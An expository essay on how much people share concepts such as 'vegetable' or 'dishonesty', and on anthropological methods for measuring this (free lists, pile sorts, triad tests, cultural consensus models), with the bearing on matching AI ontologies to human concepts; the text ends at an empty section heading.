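# How Much Human Conceptual Structure Is Shared, and Why Matching AI Ontologies to It Depends on the Answer

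## What is a concept, and what would it mean for two minds to share one?

A concept is a mental representation that a person uses to sort things, draw inferences about them and evaluate what happens. Someone who has the concept of a dog can tell dogs from foxes, expects an unfamiliar dog to bark, and may wince at seeing one kicked. Conversation, teaching and law depend on people having roughly the same concepts behind the same words, and anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have spent decades measuring how closely those concepts match. Those measurements are now also useful for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want. Many alignment proposals require finding whatever in a model's internal representations corresponds to the human concept of harm, or of honesty, which presupposes that people share a single concept of each.

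### Is a tomato a vegetable?

In 1886, four importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies into New York. The customs collector, Edward Hedden, charged them the ten per cent duty on vegetables. Fruit came in free, so the importers paid under protest and sued. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Nix v. Hedden*. Justice Horace Gray wrote that tomatoes, cucumbers and peas are botanically fruits, but that in common speech they are vegetables, because people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert.

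The two sides in court disagreed about what the word "vegetable" covers, not about any fact about tomatoes. A cook and a botanically minded importer may attach different concepts to that word. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The cook's includes carrots, lettuce and tomatoes, and the importer's leaves out the tomatoes. The intension is the set of properties a person takes to characterise the concept, such as "savoury, eaten with dinner" for the cook and "an edible part of a plant that does not hold the seeds" for the importer. When people attach measurably different concepts to one word, each concept is a variant. A tomato is a contested case because it falls under the word on one variant but not on the other.

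Since Frege, philosophers have usually defined intension as whatever determines extension, so the two cannot conflict. The psychologist Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, instead uses the terms for what people report about a word's meaning and about which things it covers, and these reports can conflict. He cites a survey in which members of scientific societies for the study of behaviour often gave definitions of "behaviour" that contradicted their own verdicts on examples. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, by Hampton and Passanisi, found that for categories such as sports and fish, people with similar intensions did not necessarily have similar extensions, or vice versa. Asking people to define a word is therefore a poor substitute for asking them about cases.

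A word like "vegetable" also belongs to a semantic domain, which is a set of words about one subject. "Fruit", "grain" and "nut" divide up that subject with it. Words for colours, kin and emotions form other domains. Moving the boundary of one word in a domain often moves the boundary of another. The importers, for example, wanted tomatoes out of "vegetables" because that would put them into "fruits".

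### What sharing a concept could mean

Whether the cook and the importer "share the concept" of a vegetable depends on what a concept is, which is not settled. The encyclopaedia entry *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out three options. Some philosophers take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express. Two people then share a concept by grasping the same meaning, although "grasping" is a metaphor that still needs explaining. Others take concepts to be abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats. Most cognitive scientists take them to be mental representations. On that view, two people never literally have the same concept, just as two copies of a newspaper are never the same sheet of paper. At best, they have representations of the same type, and theories of concepts differ over what determines the type.

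On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. A bachelor is an unmarried man, and two people share the concept if they use the same definition. But hardly any concept has a definition that everybody accepts. Philosophers have not agreed on one for "knowledge" since 1963, when Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the traditional definition, justified true belief. Prototype theory replaces the definition with a set of typical properties, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Sharing a concept is then a matter of degree, because two people's sets of properties can overlap more or less.

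Two other theories give extreme answers. The "theory theory" likens a concept to a term in a scientific theory, whose content depends on its place among all the other terms. Taken strictly, this makes sharing a concept nearly impossible, because no two people have all the same beliefs. Conceptual atomism holds that a concept is about cats because of how it is connected to cats in the world, whatever the person who has it believes about them, which makes sharing nearly automatic.

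An example in Hampton's *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle* (2015) shows why not every difference in belief can count as a difference in concept. Joanna, a zoo keeper, believes that snakes are dry to the touch, and Katy believes that they are slimy. If each woman's concept of a snake is just everything she believes about snakes, then they have different concepts and are not disagreeing about snakes. If the concept is instead tied to the actual class of snakes, they do disagree, and touching a snake will settle it. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) makes a similar distinction, using "concept" for the representation and "conception" for the information that goes with it. A patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles has a faulty conception, but the patient's concept still refers to an inflammation of the joints, so a doctor who disagrees is correcting the patient and not merely using the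 word differently.

This works for snakes and arthritis, where people can examine the thing or defer to experts on it, but less well for vegetables. Dissecting a tomato would not have decided *Nix v. Hedden*, and Hampton observes that there seems to be no higher authority on whether an avocado is a fruit or trampolining a sport. Harm and dishonesty look more like vegetables than snakes in this respect, though anyone who thinks moral words refer to facts independent of human opinion would disagree. Even if two people's words refer to the same thing, predicting what each will say about a new case also requires knowing their conceptions of it.

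### Similarity, boundaries and evaluation

A more useful question is which parts of a concept two people share. They may share its similarity structure, treating the same cases as alike and the same cases as central or marginal. They may share its boundaries, including and excluding the same things. Or they may share its role in evaluation, responding with the same approval, blame or action to whatever falls under it. In Shea's example, a person who categorizes someone as a liar responds negatively, and that response is stored with the concept.

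A model of categorisation by Steven Verheyen, Hampton and Gert Storms, which Hampton and Passanisi describe, makes it easy to see how similarity and boundaries can separate. It predicts the probability that a person will put an item in a category from two quantities: how strongly the item belongs (call it *m*) and how broad that person's category is (call it *b*). In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + b)}}$$

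Suppose two officials order acts identically as examples of torture, from electric shocks at one end to a stern letter at the other. Keeping a prisoner awake for three nights lies in between, with an invented *m* of 0.5 for both officials. An official with a broad category (*b* = 1) will call it torture with probability 0.82, and one with a narrow category (*b* = −2) will do so with probability 0.18. They draw the boundary in different places, but they share the ordering, which is the part of similarity structure that the model captures, and they may both condemn torture without exception. If they had ordered the acts differently, no change in *b* would make their judgments match. Verheyen and Storms later found groups of people who needed separate orderings for categories such as sports.

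Suppose a third official agrees with the first about every act but thinks torture is permissible when it might prevent a bombing. The two share the ordering and the boundary, but not the concept's role in evaluation. People can also share a boundary without sharing a similarity structure. Most people count penguins as birds but as odd ones, while someone who grew up beside a penguin colony may regard them as ordinary birds. They will agree about which animals are birds, but if they hear that the birds on some island have caught a disease, they may worry about different species.

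Evidence for one kind of sharing is therefore weak evidence for the others. People's judgments of which words are similar do not test where they draw the boundaries of each concept, and people who all condemn cruelty in a survey may still disagree widely about what is cruel.

### Was Nora dishonest?

Nora dislikes the soup and tells her host it is delicious. Ben says this was dishonest. Carla says it was not, because it was only a white lie.

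Ben and Carla may have different concepts of dishonesty. Perhaps Ben calls a statement dishonest whenever the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it, while Carla also requires that the speaker be seeking some advantage. They could then agree about everything Nora thought, said and ought to have done, and still disagree about whether she was dishonest. Or they may have different beliefs about the facts. Carla might suspect that Nora rather liked the soup, or that the host took the compliment as a formality and didn't believe it. Or their values may differ. Ben may think it wrong to tell a falsehood to spare someone's feelings, while Carla thinks it kind. "Dishonest" is a reproach, so Carla may avoid the word simply because she does not want to reproach Nora.

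In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to find out. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in it, and his test is to ban the expression and see whether the parties still disagree. Ben and Carla would have to stop using "dishonest" and synonyms such as "deceitful". They could still discuss whether Nora believed what she said, whether the host believed her, and whether she should have said it. If they agree on all such questions, their dispute was verbal. If they disagree about what the host believed, the dispute is factual, and asking the host should change one of their minds. If they agree on the facts but disagree about whether she should have said it, they differ in values.

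To find out what each concept is, a researcher would need more cases than the soup. They would give Ben and Carla a series of short stories, state all the facts in each, and change one detail at a time, such as whether the speaker stands to gain, whether the listener already knows the truth, or whether the statement is literally true but misleading. If Carla's verdict changes when the speaker stands to gain and Ben's does not, that is good evidence that their concepts differ. Asking separately whether the speaker did wrong will show whether Carla calls a statement dishonest merely because she blames the speaker. Repeating the exercise a week or two later guards against mistaking a passing mood for a concept.

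Stating the facts is essential here because, as Chalmers points out, two people who disagree about whether a defendant killed anybody will also disagree about the extension of "murderer", though they may mean exactly the same thing by it. People can also misapply a concept they share. In another of his examples, two speakers agree that Sue said something false but didn't believe it was false. One of them still says that she lied, mistakenly assuming that any false statement is a lie, but withdraws the charge after reflecting on what lying is. A researcher who recorded only the first answer would mistake this error for a difference in concepts, so it seems wise to let people reconsider.

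Even with good evidence, we cannot cleanly separate the sources of disagreement. To tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, we have to know which beliefs are part of the concept and which are only about the things it covers, and according to Hampton, psychologists have found no good way to do this. All birds have two legs and only some fly, yet people describing birds mention the two properties equally often and rate them equally important. Values are also hard to separate from concepts, because people may differ in how they use a concept to evaluate things. Carla's tolerance of white lies, for example, could be part of her concept of dishonesty.

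Verbal disputes can have practical consequences. The importers had to pay a ten per cent duty because the tomatoes they brought in counted as "vegetables". Chalmers makes the same point about "torture" and "terrorism": if a community applies one of those words to an act, its attitude to the act may change seriously, so which acts the words should cover is a real practical question.

### Matching one ontology to another

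In alignment theory, an agent's ontology is the set of concepts and variables in which it represents the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A chess program might have an ontology of pieces, squares and moves. A person's contains soup, promises and hurt feelings, and a large neural network's contains whatever representations its training produced. Ontology matching means finding which parts of one agent's ontology correspond to which parts of another's. Database engineers use the same term for a different task, linking the categories of one formal data vocabulary to those of another so that computers can combine the records.

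A model's concept can partly match a human one in the same ways that two people's concepts can partly match. A model might rank acts by harmfulness much as people do but use a different threshold for counting an act as harmful. Or it might use the same threshold without the representation affecting what it does.

People's concepts can also differ from one another, so it may be unclear which one an AI system should match. If a developer instructs a system to avoid harm, the instruction is only as definite as the concept of harm it relies on. Poisoning someone is harm under anyone's concept. But two people who agree on everything that happened may disagree about whether it was harm to insult someone, put a shopkeeper out of business by charging less, or keep bad news from a patient. A system that matched one person's concept perfectly would still get these cases wrong by the other's.

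## How do researchers find out which concepts people have?

To compare Ben's concept of dishonesty with Carla's, a researcher needs stories that vary the right details. The researcher must therefore already know which details might matter and which related words ("tactful", "deceitful") Ben and Carla have in mind. An anthropologist who arrives in an unfamiliar community knows neither. In the 1960s A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade began to gather this knowledge with tasks that almost anyone can do. In *A. Kimball Romney*, a memoir of her teacher, Weller (2024) credits the pair with introducing free lists and triad tests to the field, to decide between two rival models of American kin terms. Researchers still use both, usually with pile sorts after the free lists and before the triad tests.

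### Free lists

In a free list, a person names every member they can think of in a domain, such as contagious diseases or parts of the body. Gatewood, in *Culture… One Step at a Time*, reports that people name the first few items quickly and then slow down, and that many start to apologise for their short lists. He prefers a time limit, and finds 90 seconds reasonable when American college students list fish, trees or hand tools. People who cannot write can answer aloud. Dengah, Brewis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology* that as few as 20 people can give reliable information about the prominent items.

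To measure prominence, most researchers use an index that carries the name of the anthropologist J. Jerome Smith. If a list has *L* items and a given item has rank *R*, the item scores (*L* − *R* + 1)/*L* on that list. The first item always scores 1, and an item that is missing scores 0. Smith's *S* is the average over all *N* informants:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L_i - R_i + 1}{L_i}$$

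where the term for anyone who left the item out is 0. Suppose three people list vegetables. Carrots come first of four on one list and second of five on another, and the third person forgets them. The scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, so *S* = (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

Counting a zero for each person who omits an item can reverse the ranking of two items. In *AnthroTools*, Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) demonstrate their software with made-up fruit lists from 20 people. The two people who list peaches do so early, with an average score of 0.88, while the 15 who list apples average 0.76. Over all 20 people, including the zeros, apples have an *S* of 0.57 and peaches 0.09.

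*S* also combines how many people list an item with how early they list it, as Bimler and Uusküla (2021) point out in *Two Indices Are Better than One*. If ten people each list five items, an item that everyone puts last has an *S* of 0.2, and so does an item that two people put first and nobody else mentions. The first looks like a marginal member of the category that everybody knows, and the second might indicate that a minority has a different concept, so it seems wise to report the two measures separately. Small samples add noise. Adding one informant who forgets carrots would lower the item's *S* from 0.6 to 0.45, yet most studies give no margin of error. Major-Smith and Purzycki, in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, suggest resampling the lists many times to see how much *S* varies.

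Before counting the items people list, a researcher has to decide which wordings count as the same item. Gatewood gives an example in which four people each list five kinds of American cars, in 20 different wordings. If "Taurus" and "Ford Taurus" count as one item, there are 17 kinds, and none appears on more than two lists. If every Ford model counts as "Ford", there are 10 kinds, and Ford is the most common, with four mentions. Researchers routinely merge items this way. In *Sorting it out*, a study of how refugee adolescents in the United States see food, the researchers counted "Coca-Cola" as "soda" after talking to staff who knew the teenagers.

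The length of a person's list does not reliably show how much they know. People can list things they know little about. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, cites Gatewood's finding that American students who know "maple", "oak" and "elm" as names of trees very often cannot identify one. People also leave out things they know, because they forget them or do not realise that they should list everything, as Brewer (2002) observes in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*.

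### Pile sorts

The researcher next finds out how the items relate by writing them on cards and asking people to put similar ones together. The people who sort the cards need not be the ones who listed the items. *Revisiting the Pile Sort Method of User Research* (UXmatters, 2014) describes a study by Weller in which 20 Guatemalan women listed illnesses and 24 others sorted the 27 that came up most often. In the usual version, people choose their own criterion and make as many piles as they like, but they may not put all the cards in one pile or each card in its own. Gatewood says people enjoy the task and can manage 30 to 50 cards.

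Researchers also choose which items go on the cards. *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* kept foods with a salience above 0.30 but added breastmilk, which was not prominent in the lists, because of its nutritional importance. That is sensible in a study of nutrition, but it means the sorts cannot show whether the islanders would themselves have thought of breastmilk as a "young child food". Translation can also change an item. Weller notes that the most common system of sibling terms across cultures separates older from younger brothers, so an English card that reads "brother" has no one-word equivalent in a language with that system. Dengah and colleagues recommend pictures for people who do not read, but a picture of a dog shows a particular dog rather than dogs in general.

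Gatewood illustrates the analysis with two people, Fred and Janine, who sort 19 kinds of fish. Five of the fish, and an invented third sorter called Omar, are enough to show the arithmetic. Fred puts shark with barracuda ("dangerous to humans") and tuna with salmon ("grocery store fish"), and trout in another pile. Janine puts barracuda with tuna and salmon with trout, and shark elsewhere. Omar makes one pile of shark, barracuda and tuna and another of salmon and trout. For each person, every pair of fish scores 1 if the two are in the same pile and 0 if not. Averaging the three people's scores gives this matrix:

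| | Shark | Barracuda | Tuna | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Barracuda** | 2/3 | | | |
| **Tuna** | 1/3 | 2/3 | | |
| **Salmon** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | |
| **Trout** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Gatewood also asks people why they made each pile. Janine put carp, marlin and shad together because she did not know what any of them were. Without her explanation, researchers would treat the pile as evidence that she considers the three fish similar. They should instead score each fish as a pile of its own.

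### From piles to a map

Multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a picture, much as one could reconstruct a map from a table of distances between towns. A program moves points around until the pairs that people most often put together lie closest and the pairs they never put together lie farthest apart. For the five fish, a straight line is enough: shark at 0, barracuda at 1, tuna at 2, salmon at 4 and trout at 5. Every pair with 2/3 in the matrix is then one unit apart, every pair with 1/3 is two units apart, and the rest are at least three. With more items and people, a perfect arrangement is rarely possible. A number called stress measures how far the map is from a perfect fit, which has a stress of 0. For thirty items in two dimensions, *Sorting it out* accepted anything below 0.3, on the grounds that random data would very rarely fit so well.

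Hierarchical clustering works from the same matrix but produces a tree. It joins the items that people grouped together most often, then keeps joining the closest groups until everything is connected. Here shark, barracuda and tuna end up on one branch and salmon and trout on the other. The researcher still has to interpret the result, for example by deciding that the line of fish runs from sea to river.

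A scaling program will draw a map from almost any table of numbers, so producing a map doesn't show that it reflects how people think. Weller cites evidence that scaling accurately recovers real geographical maps, and that distances in maps made from similarity judgments have predicted people's reaction times and which words they recall together. But scaling assumes a continuous space with few dimensions, as Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989) note, and it will distort a domain that is organised in some other way.

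A good map of a group may also be a map of nobody in it. Suppose that half of a group sorts cod, trout, clownfish and goldfish by where they live, sea or fresh water, and the other half sorts them by whether people eat them or keep them as pets. Cod then shares a pile with trout half the time, with clownfish half the time and with goldfish never. Scaling will arrange the four fish in a neat square, with habitat along one side and use along the other, though every person in the group used only one of the two distinctions. The average matrix cannot reveal this, and the researcher has to go back to the individual sorts. (Testing whether the sorters agree well enough to average at all is the subject of the next section.)

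People also differ in how many piles they make, and researchers call the extremes lumpers and splitters. A lumper who divides 20 cards into two piles of ten puts 90 pairs together, while a splitter who makes ten piles of two puts together only 10. In a simple average, the lumper contributes nine times as many similar pairs. Burton (1975), in *Dissimilarity Measures For Unconstrained Sorting Data*, argues that small piles should count for more, because someone who makes a small pile has drawn a finer distinction. He tested three weightings on data from students who had sorted names of behaviours such as "punish", "obey" and "advise". With all three, the main division was between friendly and unfriendly behaviour. When small piles counted for more, he could tentatively make out a second dimension, from behaviour between equals to behaviour that involves dominance or status. When large piles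 counted for more, the unfriendly behaviours began to merge into one cluster and he could no longer interpret the second dimension. That version had the lowest stress, meaning that its map fit the data best, but it was also the least informative.

Burton's explanation is that many students put all the unfriendly behaviours in one pile but made several distinctions among the friendly ones. Sorting studies of a concept like harm could have the same problem. People may put two acts together simply because they disapprove of both, and a careless choice of weights could then make it seem that they draw no distinctions among bad acts. One remedy is the successive pile sort, in which each person keeps splitting and merging piles until they have built a complete tree. This takes longer, but everyone produces the same amount of data, whether they tend to make few piles or many.

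### Triads and ratings

In a triad test, people see three items at a time and pick the one most different from the other two. If someone shown bass, salmon and trout picks bass, then salmon and trout score 1 for similarity, and the two pairs that include bass score 0. Adding up the scores for each pair gives a matrix like the one from a pile sort. Everyone answers the same questions, which makes it easier to compare individuals, and an interviewer can read the questions aloud. But the number of triads grows quickly. For *n* items it is *n*!/(3!(*n* − 3)!), so eight items make 56 triads, ten make 120 and nineteen make 969. A balanced design, which uses only a selection of triads but includes every pair equally often, raises the practical limit to about 25 items.

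Romney and D'Andrade asked 116 high-school students to pick the odd one out from every set of three among eight male kin terms. According to Boster, most American English speakers who see *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson* pick *father*. That fitted Romney and D'Andrade's model, in which grandfather and grandson are two ends of the same relationship, and counted against a rival model that ordered kin by generation. But Boster adds that most people pick the grandson when the words are *my grandfather*, *my father* and *my grandson*, because "my" makes them think of three particular people, two of whom are older men. He concludes that the case against the rival model is fragile. Weller is more confident, and cites later statistical comparisons that also favoured Romney and D'Andrade's model. Even if she is right about kinship, people evidently have more than one similarity structure for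 the same words, and a small change in the question can determine which one a researcher measures.

The most direct method is to ask people to rate how similar two items are, sometimes against a standard pair. Ratings capture degrees of similarity that a pile sort loses, since a sorter can only put trout and tuna together or apart. One person's ratings can also be detailed enough to map that person's concepts without pooling data from others. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 171 for 19 items to 435 for 30. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (2018) describes sorting as faster but less sensitive to differences in relatedness. Ratings and full triad tests suit a small domain or a comparison of individuals, while pile sorts suit a first look at a large domain.

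Some newer work doesn't use similarity judgments. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) lists other responses researchers can collect, including definitions, features, substitute words and free associations. Software converts the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and the researcher compares one person's embeddings with another's. Researchers don't have to choose a set of cards, but the distances depend on the software as well as on the people.

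### Fourteen students and their fish

Gatewood ran the whole sequence on one domain, fish, with a class of 14 college students. Each student had 90 seconds to list kinds of fish, and together they produced 226 entries covering 115 kinds. Goldfish appeared on ten lists, trout and salmon on eight each, and 72 kinds on only one. Open-ended tasks often produce a long tail of rare answers like this. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), where people organised images with concepts of their own, about 60% of the concepts were each given by only one participant. Since people forget so much when they list, the tail of a free list is poor evidence that their concepts differ.

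Gatewood then chose 19 of the 115 fish. The students sorted them on one day and did a balanced set of triads in the next class. The two maps looked much alike, with stress of 0.15 for the sorts and 0.20 for the triads. The correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.74. He would normally expect better, but he had only 14 sorters instead of the usually recommended 30 to 40, and he had given every student the same selection of triads.

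Two quite different tasks, the pile sort and the triads, produced roughly the same structure for the group but not consistent results for individuals. Students who sorted the fish much as their classmates did were no more likely than others to answer the triads as their classmates did. One student, Jennifer, had the least typical pile sort in the class but some of the most typical triad answers. With so few students this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to infer a person's concept from a single task.

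### Is a clam a fish?

Two of the students' lists included clams, and two included jellyfish. Unless those students were writing down sea creatures in a hurry, their concept of a fish covers more animals than a biologist's. Twelve students left out clams, but most of them also left out cod, which they would surely have accepted as a fish. A free list can therefore give some evidence that a person's concept includes an item, but almost none that it excludes one.

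Sorts, triads and similarity ratings do not help with this, because the researcher has already decided what goes on the cards. If Gatewood had added a clam, many students would probably have put it in a pile by itself, whether they considered it an odd fish or not a fish. The two officials in the previous section, who ranked acts identically but disagreed about which ones counted as torture, could also produce identical pile sorts.

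The same gap appears with moral concepts. In *'They treat us like machines'*, migrant workers sorted 94 statements about labour exploitation into piles, named the piles, and rated from 1 to 5 how important each statement was in making a situation exploitative. The ratings come close to recording each worker's intension of exploitation. But two workers could give identical ratings and still disagree about whether a job with unpaid overtime and decent housing is exploitative. A researcher would discover this only by describing the job and asking them.

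## How can agreement between people be measured when there is no answer key?

Suppose a researcher describes fifty jobs to each of thirty migrant workers and asks which ones are exploitative. The workers will not all agree. One may have misheard a description, another may have answered carelessly, and a third may have a different concept of exploitation. Any answer key has to come from the workers' own answers. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed that, under certain assumptions, the pattern of agreement between people is enough to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

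One approach starts from the idea that knowledge makes people agree. If tennis players and people who have never played answer the same questions about tennis, the players will agree with one another more often than the non-players will, because their knowledge leads them to the same answers, while people who are guessing tend to give different ones.

### Competence from agreement alone

In the cultural consensus model, the answer key is the set of answers that the group shares. A person's competence, *D*, is the probability that they know the key's answer to a question. It measures agreement with the group and not truth. Someone who doesn't know the answer picks one of the *L* options at random, so the probability of a correct answer is

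$$P(\text{correct}) = D + \frac{1-D}{L}$$

On yes–no questions, a person with a competence of 0.7 will be right 85% of the time: 70% from knowledge and 15% from luck.

Without a key, nobody can count a person's correct answers, but anyone can count how often two people match. Persons *i* and *j* will match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if neither knows it and their guesses coincide. Adding up the probabilities gives

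$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{D_i(1-D_j)}{L} + \frac{D_j(1-D_i)}{L} + \frac{(1-D_i)(1-D_j)}{L} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

If *M* is the proportion of questions on which the two actually matched, the researcher can put it on the left-hand side and solve for the product of their competences:

$$D_iD_j = \frac{LM-1}{L-1}$$

This corrects the match rate *M* for guessing. For yes–no questions it is 2*M* − 1, so two people who match half the time, as they would on average by flipping coins, score 0.

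One product is not enough to find two competences, but three people supply three products. Suppose Ana, Bilal and Chloe answer a long list of yes–no questions about which diseases are contagious. Their competences are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which the researcher does not know. Ana and Bilal will match on about 74% of the questions, Ana and Chloe on 70%, and Bilal and Chloe on 65%. After the correction these become 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the one that leaves her out gives

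$$D_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64$$

so Ana's competence is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Bilal and 0.5 for Chloe.

With more than three people, there are more products than unknowns. A group of 41 has 820 pairs, and no set of 41 competences will fit all of them exactly, so a program looks for the set with the smallest total squared error. The extra pairs are useful because the model can now fit badly if the people don't share a key. With only three people, some set of competences will nearly always reproduce their match rates, whether or not they share one.

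### From competence to an answer key

The researcher can then weight each person's answers by their competence. Suppose Ana says that tonsillitis is not contagious, and Bilal and Chloe say that it is. On yes–no questions, the odds that a person with competence *D* is right are (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*), which gives 9 for Ana, 4 for Bilal and 3 for Chloe. Odds from independent people multiply, so Bilal and Chloe together count for 12 against Ana's 9. The probability that the key's answer is "contagious" is therefore 12/21, or 57%. If Chloe's competence had been 0.2, her odds would have been 1.5 instead of 3, and Ana would have outweighed the other two by 9 to 6.

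The same arithmetic determines how many people a study needs. At a competence of 0.7, one person's answer gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in its favor. A lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1, enough for 99% confidence, so a six-to-three split among nine people settles a question. At least six of the nine will answer correctly about 97% of the time. In Romney and colleagues' table of sample sizes, nine is therefore the smallest number of people that will settle 95% of the questions with 99% confidence at an average competence of 0.7. The number rises to 14 at 0.6 and 23 at 0.5.

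These sample sizes are much smaller than the hundreds or thousands of respondents that psychological testing usually requires. They are correct if the whole group shares a single key. If one person in five follows a different key, a random sample of nine has a 13% chance of including nobody who does, and it will rarely include enough of them to reveal the second key.

### What the model assumes, and how to test it

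The model makes three assumptions. The first is that everyone answers from the same key. The second is that, apart from the influence of the key, people answer independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make the same mistake likelier in anyone else. The third is that all the questions are equally difficult, so that a person's competence is the same for each. (The simplest version also assumes that people who are guessing have no preference for "yes" or "no".)

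Suppose a table of corrected match rates has a row and a column for each person. If the assumptions hold, every entry is the product of two people's competences, so a single list of numbers, one per person, generates the whole table. Factor analysis finds the list that comes closest to doing this, then a second list that best accounts for what is left over, and so on. Each list has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be several times the second. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) sets out the criteria that researchers came to use: the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody's competence should be negative.

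Romney and colleagues first tested the model on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students in a university student union 40 true-or-false statements of general knowledge. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from the students' actual scores. In two multiple-choice class examinations, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89. The responses of only four students, two of them weak, were enough to get 37 of the 40 answers right.

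With all 41 students, the inferred key was wrong about one statement, that an actor called Burton played Spartacus. Most of the students believed it, but the actor was Kirk Douglas. Both the researchers' key and the inferred one also mark it true that Nero fiddled while Rome burned, which is a legend, and false that the city Vesuvius destroyed in AD 79 was Herculaneum, though the eruption destroyed Herculaneum as well as Pompeii. The model recovers what people agree on, including their shared errors. That is a serious defect for learning about Roman history, but much less of one for learning what people count as a vegetable, where common usage may be all there is to get right.

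They then analyzed data from Weller, who had asked people in a Guatemalan town to divide 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones, and into those that need hot remedies and those that need cold ones. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. The researchers wondered whether the town had two hot–cold traditions, but the 12 people with positive values did not share a key either. Many anthropologists had assumed that hot and cold were a shared system of belief in Latin America, but these people, who had much the same concept of contagion, did not agree on which diseases needed hot or cold remedies.

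The model's confidence in the contagion result is also questionable. It classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, even though ten of the 24 people said that tonsillitis was not contagious. The model gets this confidence by multiplying odds. At a competence of 0.82, each answer contributes odds of about 10 to 1, so a lead of four votes gives odds of about 10,000 to 1. But if everyone had that competence on every question, ten or more people would get a given question wrong only about once in 50,000 times. More likely, tonsillitis was a harder question than the others, or some people had a different view of it. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that unequal difficulty did little harm overall, but they warned against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question. This limitation matters because someone comparing concepts would most want reliable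 answers in contested cases.

### Ratings and pile sorts

When people rate jobs from 1 to 5 for how exploitative they are, exact matches are too strict a measure of agreement. Researchers instead use an informal version of the model, which replaces the corrected match rate with the correlation between two people's ratings. A person's competence is then the correlation between their ratings and the key, rather than a probability. The multiplication rule still applies, so if one key underlies all the ratings, two people whose ratings correlate 0.9 and 0.7 with it should correlate 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with each other. The key is an average of everyone's ratings, with more weight given to people with higher competence. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies consensus theory to language models, uses a calculation of this kind.

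However, correlation ignores how high or low a person's ratings are overall. If one person rates every job a point higher than another does, their ratings still correlate perfectly. Like a pile sort, the informal version therefore cannot show whether two people draw the boundary in the same place.

The informal version does help check whether it is reasonable to average a group's pile sorts. In the earlier example, half of a group sorted cod, trout, clownfish and goldfish by habitat and the other half by use. Two people from the same half put exactly the same pairs together, so their sorts have a correlation of 1. Two people from different halves never put the same pair together, so their sorts have a correlation of −0.5. The first eigenvalue is three times the second, which just meets the usual standard. But values on the first factor are positive for everyone in one half and negative for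 everyone in the other, so a researcher who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the group agreed.

### Consensus that depends on the sample

The anthropologist Aunger doubted that the model could reliably find a group's shared beliefs. He had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about the foods they avoid. He varied the data as accidents of fieldwork might have, for example by leaving out the youngest people, choosing different questions or coding the answers differently, and reran the analysis each time. The inferred keys differed significantly. Keys from random samples of different sizes within one ethnic group varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. A person's competence also depended on who else was in the sample, and people with high competence were not more intelligent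 or better schooled than others, nor were they the recognised keepers of tradition.

Aunger admits that he broke some unwritten rules of consensus analysis and that his referees objected to his procedures. Someone who recodes the data and reselects the sample often enough will find a combination that gives a different answer. Still, fieldworkers do have to decide whom to ask and what to ask, so his results are a good reason to repeat an analysis on several subsamples before relying on the answer key it produces.

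Aunger also argues that agreement and culture can each occur without the other. Beliefs about hot and cold foods go back to Hippocrates, and people surely learn them from one another, yet studies repeatedly find too little agreement to pass the test. Americans have no such tradition, but those whom Boster and Weller asked to class foods as hot or cold agreed with one another as much as people who have one, apparently by thinking about spiciness and serving temperature. Aunger therefore prefers to define culture as whatever people learn from others, even if few people share it.

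Defenders of the model reply that its main purpose is more modest. Stephen Borgatti, whom Aunger quotes, values it for giving clear criteria for when to combine people's answers. Romney argues that researchers need estimates of competence to study differences within a group in any detail. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) answer the complaint that agreement is not truth. They say consensus models are meant to find what each culture holds to be true, whereas other methods of pooling judgments are meant to find the facts.

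It hardly matters whether the Americans learned their hot–cold distinction or improvised it if the question is whether people share a concept, because they agreed and would probably agree about another food too. The answer key's dependence on the sample is more troubling. If the key changes when a few teenagers drop out, it is weak evidence of what people in general mean by a word.

### Passing the test with two concepts

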